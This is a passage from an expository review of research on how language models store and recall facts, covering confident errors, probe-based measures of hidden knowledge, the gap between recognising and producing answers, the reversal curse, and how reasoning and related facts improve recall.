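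Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts had confidence above the threshold. The researchers had removed 10–45% of the apparent errors because they might have been correct answers worded differently, so mislabeled answers are unlikely to explain the result. With natural prompts in *HACK*, the range was 9–43%. By the earlier estimate, errors on known facts were only 4–10% of all errors, so confident errors on known facts would be less than about 5% of all errors.

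Tuned models were again more confident when wrong. In one test, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Confidence was also no lower in Gemma-2-27B than in the 9-billion-parameter version.

Confident errors recurred across prompts more often than expected by chance. In the base Llama model on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Some extra overlap is expected, because an answer with a high probability is less likely to change when the prompt does. Still, given this result, these errors are unlikely to be just random slips.

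Such errors are hard to catch by withholding uncertain answers, because the model is confident in them. In *HACK*, confidence-based methods worked well on errors in general but much less well on confident errors about facts the model knew. Probes trained on hidden states did better, and they improved further when trained on more of these confident errors.

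## When the model ranks the right answer first but never produces it

Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model produced it in all six attempts. But a model could hold an answer that it never produces. To look for such answers, researchers need a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

An early hint came in 2024, when Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer was correct. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the information about correctness was mainly in specific tokens, and that Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Louisiana" in a full sentence. Their probes could also predict which type of error a model was likely to make, and sometimes favoured the right answer when the model consistently wrote a wrong one. But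 probes trained on one dataset did poorly on others, so they had probably not learned a general marker of truth.

Such a probe may also succeed by picking up the model's uncertainty rather than knowledge of the answer, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out*. A model can be unsure about "Texas" without having any idea that the answer is "Louisiana". They therefore tested whether right answers scored higher than wrong answers to the same question.

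### Knowledge as a ranking

Their measure, K, needs a list of plausible answers to a question, some correct and some incorrect, and a score for each. It pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and counts how often the correct one wins:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

In principle, K also averages over different wordings of the question. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. A second measure, K\*, represents perfect knowledge of the fact: it is 1 if the correct answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise.

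A model's K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while internal scores can also use its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every possible external score, by more than chance would explain.

Nobody can test every possible external score, so the researchers chose three. The simplest is the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks with every extra token, so the second score corrects for length. The third, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the option "correct" when a separate prompt asks whether a proposed answer to a question is correct.

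The internal score was a probe's estimate of how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, based on the model's hidden state after it processed the question followed by that answer.

### Who makes the Volvo B58?

For example, they asked Gemma-2-9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Corrected for length | P(True) | Probe |
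|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Output probability ranks the correct answer higher in three of them, because "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none. P(True) ranks the correct answer higher in five pairs, not counting a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

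The probe's scores are all below 0.5, so it would reject even the right answers if it judged each candidate separately. K depends only on the order of the scores. Both right answers also share the word "Volvo" with the question, and none of the wrong ones do, so a rule that looked only for shared words would also score 8/8. The example illustrates the measure well, but it is weak evidence that Gemma knew who makes the bus.

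### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these four kinds because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. A capital city would be easier to guess, since there are only about 200.

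For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer, which comes from taking the most probable token at each step, and 1,000 sampled answers. They added the reference answer by hand for the 64% of questions where it was missing. They used only one wording of each question because the experiment was already expensive.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged which candidates were correct. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments and estimated that it was right more than 99% of the time. Exact string matching would have identified only 19–40% of the correct answers, depending on the kind of question. One wrong label can still change K\* from 0 to 1 or back.

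They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, after removing any overlap with the facts in the test. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. This addresses the problem of uncertainty, because if the wrong answers had come from questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to recognize unfamiliar subjects instead of wrong answers.

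The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scores for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so a K of 0.7 compared with 0.5 would be a 40% gap. They don't mean that a model encodes 40% more facts than appear in its answers.

P(True) was the best external score in every case. It also explains why Llama's gap is so small, since the probe beat the other two scores by much more. Some of what Llama fails to write in an answer can be recovered without access to its hidden states, by showing it the answer and asking whether it is right.

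### Answers missing from a thousand samples

For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it first for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those without a correct sample. Random scores would put the right answer first in only one of every *n* + 1 questions with *n* wrong candidates, so luck is a poor explanation unless the lists were very short.

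Gekhman and colleagues also give a stricter figure of 7.2%, which counts only questions where none of the samples was correct in any wording, the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, and K\* was 1.

A thousand samples cannot show that an answer is impossible for the model to produce. If an answer has probability *p*, the chance that it never appears is:

(1 − *p*)^1000

An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, and an answer with a probability of three in a thousand has a 5% chance. Most of the missing answers therefore had a probability of at most a few in a thousand, so asking again would rarely produce them.

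These cases differ from the near misses in the previous two sections. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that correct answers are often among a model's high-probability candidates even when it writes something else or says that it is unsure. By contrast, an answer that never appears in a thousand samples has almost no probability of being produced. If the model has stored the fact, it is lost long before the last step.

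The added answer is also the only candidate the model did not generate. A score sensitive to unfamiliar text could single it out for that reason, and a score that was higher for less probable answers would rank it first almost every time. The probe is unlikely to have learned such a rule, because every right answer in its training data was the model's own greedy answer.

### Choosing among samples with a probe

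If a probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, we should be able to use it to choose the best of a thousand samples. Gekhman and colleagues compared this method with other ways of choosing.

| How they chose the answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| One random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
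| Most frequent sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest output probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 12% in relative terms, or 2.5 percentage points. When the reference answer was added to the list, the improvement was 52%. A user could get only the 12% gain, since adding the reference answer requires already knowing it.

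A perfect judge would have found a correct answer among the samples for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picked one for only 23.7%. It therefore chose a wrong answer in nearly half of the cases where a right one was available. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of those right answers were lucky guesses, which the model could not recognize as correct. The probe lost about 21 percentage points by missing right answers in the samples, and only about 8 because the samples contained none.

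Gemma had the largest gap between internal and external K, yet it gained least from the probe, with or without the reference answer. K measures how pairs of answers are ranked, and it can rise a lot without the right answer ever reaching first place. A large gap in K is therefore weak evidence of how many wrong answers a probe could correct.

A probe that picks right answers may not be detecting hidden knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that chose among four sampled answers to each question from a looped model, which runs its hidden states through the same layers several times. On 39 test questions with both right and wrong samples, the probe picked a right answer for 34, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it contained a final-answer line,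 succeeded on 35. Most sets of four included an answer that the software could not read, and avoiding that answer was often enough to get a right one. After the experimenter replaced the unreadable answers, the probe still beat chance, with 27 out of 32 against an expected 20.7, but the simple selector again did about as well.

### Recognition takes less than production

Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to the tip-of-the-tongue state and to the difference between understanding a word and retrieving it. The probe tests recognition, because it reads a hidden state that the model computes after processing the candidate answer. A high score for "Volvo Buses" doesn't show that this name was anywhere in the hidden states while the model was writing "BMW".

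In Ruscio and Thompson's readable failures, the model had computed the hidden states from the question alone. Here, however, the answer itself works as a cue, so the probe may be detecting a stored association that the question never activated.

Recognizing an answer can also take much less information than producing it. Suppose a model has kept only a vague trace of an author's name, which fits one name in a hundred. Out of 10,000 possible authors, 100 fit, so a guess among them is right 1% of the time. But if the right name is on a list with 20 random wrong ones, it is the only name that fits in 82% of cases (0.99²⁰). Such a model would often have a K\* of 1 without having stored the whole name. The wrong candidates in *Inside-Out* were harder to rule out than random names, because they came from the model and may have fitted the same trace. Still, ranking the right answer first on a limited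 list is weaker evidence of knowledge than the term "perfect knowledge" suggests.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked the two abilities during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on short statements of these facts. They periodically tested whether each model could supply the answer, confirm a correct one and reject an incorrect one.

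All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, verification accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but the smallest Phi model's generation never caught up. After further training on unrelated facts, generation accuracy collapsed, while verification accuracy declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

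A model that recognizes an answer but never produces it may therefore have only partly learned the fact, or partly forgotten it. If so, the model may not contain a complete answer for a better reading method to find. A few more mentions of the fact in training might help more.

Recognition was also less selective than production. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to a fact in the training text, the models soon produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. Accepting the right answer is therefore poor evidence that a model knows it, unless the model also rejects the alternatives. K is better evidence than a yes-or-no test because it compares the right answer with wrong ones.

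A model can also choose the wrong answer when the right one is in the prompt, as it is in a multiple-choice question. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option from the model's hidden states and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was often more than 90% accurate. For some questions the two probes predicted different options, so difficulty producing a name cannot be the only obstacle.

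### What the labels teach the probe

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, so some of its success could come from the labels. The probe cannot simply have memorized the test answers, because the training and test facts did not overlap. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, but it could still learn which features usually accompany a right answer to a question about spouses or record labels. The model contains those features but doesn't necessarily combine them this way when it answers.

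The probe was trained on 2,000 questions and the three external scores were not, so the comparison is uneven. A weighted combination of the three scores, with weights fitted to the same questions, would still count as external under the definition. If it matched the probe, the remaining knowledge would not be hidden in Gekhman and colleagues' sense.

Training can also narrow the gap between how a model ranks candidate answers when it generates them and how it ranks them when it checks them. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found large gaps in question answering and other tasks, and a training method based on these rankings reduced them by 31.8% on average. The gap is therefore partly a product of training and need not be permanent.

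The form of the answers is a harder problem. The right answers in the probe's training data exactly matched entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, while the wrong ones came from a sampling setting that tends to produce odd text. A probe could learn to give tidy names higher scores, and the reference answers added to the test were also tidy names from Wikidata. This might raise K\* even when the model doesn't know the particular fact. Scoring each candidate from its text alone would show how large the effect is.

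Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tried such a control on a different task. They had models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. Ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could easily recognize as bad answers. Wrong names of spouses and authors are harder to recognize from the text alone, but Villuri and colleagues note that earlier work on hidden knowledge did not include this control.

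### Is the hidden knowledge already in the output?

Villuri and colleagues also object more broadly that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the model's logits. They gave models a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked them to answer only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning.

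Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet a probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions very well, and so could the margin between the YES and NO logits. For example, if the margin is 6 for a valid conclusion and 4 for an invalid one, the valid one ranks higher, but the model answers YES to both because both margins are above zero. Moving the threshold by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

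The table compares the two signals by AUC, the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one. AUC resembles K, except that AUC compares answers across different questions.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | AUC of the logit margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

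The probe's advantage was under 0.08 in the smallest model and about 0.01 in the others. Some hidden information remained, since the probe correctly judged 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong.

A badly placed threshold cannot explain the results of *Inside-Out*, however. K depends only on the order of the scores, and moving a threshold doesn't change the order. P(True) is also equivalent to the margin that Villuri and colleagues recommend. Gekhman and colleagues calculated it from the logits of just two options, "correct" and "incorrect":

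P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

P(True) rises with the margin, so both rank the candidates in the same order. The probe still beat P(True) for all three models. The task may explain the difference between the two studies, since the premises of a logical argument are in the prompt, whereas the model has to retrieve the maker of a bus from its parameters.

More generally, the gap will look much larger if a researcher compares a probe only with the answer a model writes than if they compare it with the model's own verdict on that answer. Llama's 14% shows how much of the gap can disappear.

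### Evidence from larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because sampling and judging a thousand answers per question takes a lot of compute. It is an open question whether K shows a similar gap in larger models, and the closest evidence comes from other measures.

Ashuach and colleagues tested whether probes predict a model's accuracy better from its own hidden states than from another model's. In their three main models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the advantage was about 5%, and it appeared only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They report the same overall trends for the larger Qwen3-32B. But the probes use only the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly, so they don't show that the model could pick out the right answer.

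The evidence for frontier models is behavioural. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score for 50% of the games, but when shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. At these rates, if the model were asked separately about a correct and an incorrect score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the incorrect one in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). In the rest, it would accept both or neither. More reasoning effort did not make the model much better at producing the scores.

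The same difference appeared in Google's Gemini 3 models, and in both families it was larger in the smaller models. It nearly disappeared for well-documented facts, such as recent closing values of the S&P 500 share index. These results fit the explanation from the training experiments that a fact must appear more often in the training data for a model to produce it than to recognize it.

On very hard questions, the gap between recognizing a right answer and producing it may instead widen as models become more capable. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark built from unsolved questions, reports that models' ability to check candidate answers grew faster than their ability to generate them, although the pattern became noisier with more models. Checking an answer to such a question can involve working through an argument, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean that stronger models store more facts they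 cannot produce.

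## When a stored fact comes out only with context or reasoning

An answer that never appears in a thousand samples may still appear if the prompt changes. In *Inside-Out*, every sample came from the same short wording of the question. Adding a passage about the subject, or letting the model reason before answering, might have brought out some of the hidden knowledge without a probe. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues tested both on 13 models. Their tests needed only the models' answers, so they could include GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

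For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played their first gig, yet name the wrong band when asked who played their first gig there.

### Separate tests for storage and recall

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which most models have probably seen in training. It has 2,150 facts, each linking two items in a passage, such as a band and a club. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the passage, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one.

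Each fact has ten tasks, two of which test encoding. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, the same passage ends with a question. Four more test knowledge without the passage, using a direct and a reverse question, each worded once closely to Wikipedia and once more naturally. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

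Each model answered every task eight times, and another model graded the answers:

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The formula leaves out answers that were too vague or incomplete to call right or wrong. A model passes a task if its grade is above 0.5. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage tasks without reasoning, which here means text the model writes before its answer. It counts as knowing the fact if it passes all four questions. The tests sort facts into five knowledge profiles.

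| Profile | Meaning | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without reasoning | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with reasoning | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with reasoning | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
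| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known with reasoning | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. For GPT-5, these facts made up 33.7% of the total, and it recovered 21.5 percentage points of that.

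Larger Gemma models stored far more facts than smaller ones, but their recall did not keep up. From 1 to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. For the strongest models, most of the remaining failures were recall failures by these definitions. However, Wikipedia's opening paragraphs cover fairly prominent facts, so the same models may have many more encoding failures on less prominent ones.

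### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would count as encoding 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66% of them (0.9⁴). That 33-point gap would be about the same as GPT-5's, even though all the tasks were equally hard.

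Real results are not independent, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next. In the published figures for GPT-5, the model passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It therefore missed at least one direct question and at least one reverse question for only roughly 8% of those facts (17 + 26 − 35).

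| What counts as knowing | Facts GPT-5 encodes and knows without reasoning | Gap from the 95% it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Passing all four questions | 62% | 34 points |
| Passing both direct questions | 79% | 16 points |
| Passing both questions in at least one direction | 88% | 7 points |

About half of the gap thus comes from also requiring the reverse answer. The direct questions are the fairest comparison because they have the same answer as the encoding tasks. A model that completes the passage with "the Boardwalk" has not shown that it can recall Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk. Even on the direct questions, GPT-5 scored 16 points lower without the passage, so part of the gap is real.

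The passage may also help a model guess. In one case, the model reads a passage naming the singer, drummer and keyboardist who formed the band Love and Money, then has to name the bassist. The short direct question describes the three only as former members of another band. Gemma-3-1B passed an encoding task for just 14% of the facts, so the passages can't often give the answer away. But a larger model knows more about most subjects and could guess better. Testing models on facts that became public after their training would show how much guessing contributes.

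Calderon and colleagues made several other checks:

- They tried five other pass marks. Even at 0.99, the strongest models encoded nearly every fact, and reasoning remained necessary for more than 10% of facts.
- They regraded 4,160 answers with GPT-5, which agreed with the original grader on 98.2%.
- They estimated that eight answers per task fixed the share of passed tasks to within half a percentage point.
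- They compared the two wordings of each question in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences.

The last result is about averages, so a model could still miss different facts under each wording. All of these checks also keep the rule of one pass for encoding and four for knowing, so they do not address the main way the definitions widen the gap.

### Rare facts

The definitions matter less when the same tests compare different groups of facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed 20% of Wikipedia pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those it encoded. For the least-viewed 20%, it encoded 94.5% and directly recalled 63.3% of those. Encoding was thus 5 points lower for the rarer facts and recall was 21 points lower, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that strong models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

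That comparison understates the effect of rarity on storage, because the encoding scores are close to their maximum. Rare facts failed the encoding test eleven times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), but among encoded facts, rare ones failed the recall test only 2.4 times as often (36.7% against 15.4%). Still, among the rare facts that Gemini-3-Pro did not know directly, far more passed the encoding test than failed it.

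A model that can recall a rare fact when completing a familiar passage hasn't necessarily stored it as firmly as a popular one. Like the partly learned facts in Davidson and colleagues' experiments, a rare fact might leave a trace strong enough to complete the passage but too weak to answer a question asked without it.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the difficulty with reverse questions earlier, in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When the training sentences put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but almost never the right description from the name. When the sentences put the name first, it gave the right description from the name 50% of the time, but never the right name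 from the description.

In the name-first case, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. This differs from the near misses in earlier sections, where the right answer had some support in the output. Yet models can easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so they can do the logic.

The reversal curse seems to affect real facts too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but failed to name him when asked who her son is. The researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data, but they suspect that the data more often mentions the celebrity before the parent.

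Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions but struggle to recall it in reverse, because the difficulty disappeared with multiple choice. With four options to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the rest did about equally well on both.

An earlier experiment suggests another explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the same kind of invented facts. They tested each model with open-ended questions, scored by word overlap with the right answer, and with four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25% on average.

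| Order in training | Open: give the description | Open: give the name | Choose the description | Choose the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 92–97% | 0–4% | 65–75% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 5–11% | 85–94% | 24–28% | 22–31% |

Models trained on sentences that put the name before the description could choose the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* from a list but could not name him unaided. Models trained on sentences with the description first could name him, but they did no better than chance when choosing from the list.

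Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start from names. If the options include Uriah Hawthorne, the model can recall what Hawthorne did and check it against the question. This works only if it learned in training to get from the name to the description. When the researchers asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing a name, that fact began with a name 71–97% of the time.

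A model could answer WikiProfile's reverse multiple-choice questions in the same way, by recalling where each of the four bands listed first played. That is the direction in which it learned the fact. A correct answer would then show that the model knows where Oasis first played, but not that it has stored a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

Even when training in both directions succeeds, a model may store the fact as two separate memories. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of sentences during training and had models fill them in. For facts about invented celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy from near zero to 86% in BERT-Large, a model with 340 million parameters, and to 45% in Gemma-3-4B. But reverse accuracy stayed at zero if training never required a model to predict the item that came first in the sentence.

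In the models that could answer in reverse, the internal states for a fact and its reversal remained far apart. A linear classifier could not reliably distinguish the step between these states from a step between the states for two different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had stored the two directions separately, though a more complex link between them is possible. The experiment covered only small models and invented facts. If larger models also store each direction separately, a model that fails a reverse question may not have stored the fact in that direction, even though it has stored it in the direct one.

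### Why reasoning helps with a simple fact

Reasoning helps most with the questions that are hardest for models to answer without it. It raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. For Gemini-3-Pro, it added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. On a reverse question, the model may write down several bands and then recall where each first played, so it could reach Oasis without any stored link from the Boardwalk to the band.

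Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, also found that reasoning improves recall. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to other TriviaQA questions raised this to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, which has much harder questions, the same training added only 0.6 points, bringing the score to 4.1%. A model of this size may lack many of the facts that SimpleQA tests.

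The training did not noticeably improve the written reasoning. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many of the newly correct cases the model just wrote the right answer sooner.

Reasoning and a first-token cue also seem to recover many of the same answers. Sok and colleagues had two Llama-3.1 models reason through each question 16 times. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected in the 8-billion-parameter model and 62% in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 59% and 47% of all errors. Some of these successes could be luck, since each model had 16 chances per question.

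Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for the benefit of reasoning. It might make answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help the model recall the fact itself.

With reasoning, GPT-5 and most of the Gemini models were more likely to answer a question correctly in all eight attempts, which greater variety in their answers would not explain. When asked to think step by step, the Gemma models, which have no special training in reasoning, were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently.

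Inference is harder to rule out. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not state directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The researchers take this as evidence that the models recalled the facts rather than inferred them. But a model that has not encoded a fact probably also knows less about the subject, so it would have less to infer from.

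### Extra computation without extra content

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what reasoning contributes. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The models answered 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions about the same four kinds of fact as in *Inside-Out*. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right.

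Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, even with many samples, and nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA at some values of *k*. Reasoning therefore brought out answers that the model almost never gave without it, besides making likely answers slightly more likely. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions needed only one fact, and the researchers found no sign that reasoning helped more with the complex ones.

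To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Real reasoning gave about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions, so the meaningless text produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy that real reasoning did.

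Part of that gain could come from the switch, if the model works better in reasoning mode. As a control, the researchers left the mode on but supplied "Let me think." only once. The model did better with the longer filler, so the extra length must have helped. Every added token gives the model another pass through all its layers, and later tokens can use the results through attention. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer.

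In one case, Gemini gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the correct year, 2018, with either its own reasoning or the long filler, but was wrong again with a single "Let me think." Its reasoning contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search, with no useful facts.

Lengthening the filler improved pass@k on SimpleQA up to about 2,048 tokens, after which pass@k declined. No length of filler matched real reasoning across the full range of samples, so the reasoning's content must also help.

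### Related facts as a route to the answer

The reasoning often listed facts related to the question. To test whether these facts helped, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them and removed any that repeated the question or stated its answer. They gave the remaining list to the same model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, while meaningless text of the same length recovered much less. When they left reasoning mode on but replaced the reasoning with the list, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with full reasoning. They call the effect factual priming.

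For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning switched off, Gemini wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and identified Birendra as the tenth. The researchers then removed the statement identifying Birendra and gave the model the first nine names, and it answered correctly with reasoning off. When given meaningless text instead of the names, it answered with the seventh king.

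The filter removed only facts that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of meaningless text. Part of the benefit therefore came from seeing the answer in the list, and part came from facts that did not mention it.

This changes the picture of a model that holds an answer but cannot put it into words. In the Nepal example, the model first needed to write about other kings, and it computed the answer from text that included those words. Writing them was therefore part of retrieving the fact. Before that, "Birendra" may not have been in any hidden state, even though the parameters encoded the fact. A tool that reads the hidden states at the end of the question might then find no answer to translate.

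### When the intermediate facts are false

When a model generates related facts before answering, false ones can lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a Gemini model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

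Hard questions could account for much of this difference, since a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared correct and faulty reasoning about the same question. They plotted the success rate with faulty reasoning against the rate with correct reasoning, with one point per question. If false facts did no harm, the fitted line should have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so the effect was much weaker than the overall percentages suggest.

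Even these slopes may exaggerate the harm. Random error in the success rates for correct reasoning also flattens the line, and some of those rates could be based on as few as ten attempts. A false fact and a wrong answer could both result from the same failure to recall the subject, without the false fact causing the wrong answer.

In a simulation, choosing reasoning with no false facts still raised the chance of a right answer from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Choosing reasoning that mentioned any facts at all gave more than half of these gains. Checking the facts required a web search, which a user could have used to look up the answer instead.

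## Hallucinations with no correct answer behind them

Extra context and longer reasoning can help a model state a fact only if the model has stored it or can work it out from other facts. When a question is about something that doesn't exist, the model has no right answer, yet many models still give an answer.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbial species names. The models had to assign each species to a knowledge group, and the prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. The models answered "NA" 66% of the time and assigned a group in nearly all other cases. Error rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. No model could have learned anything about these species, so the differences must come from how readily each model answers "NA".

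### Why rare facts produce errors

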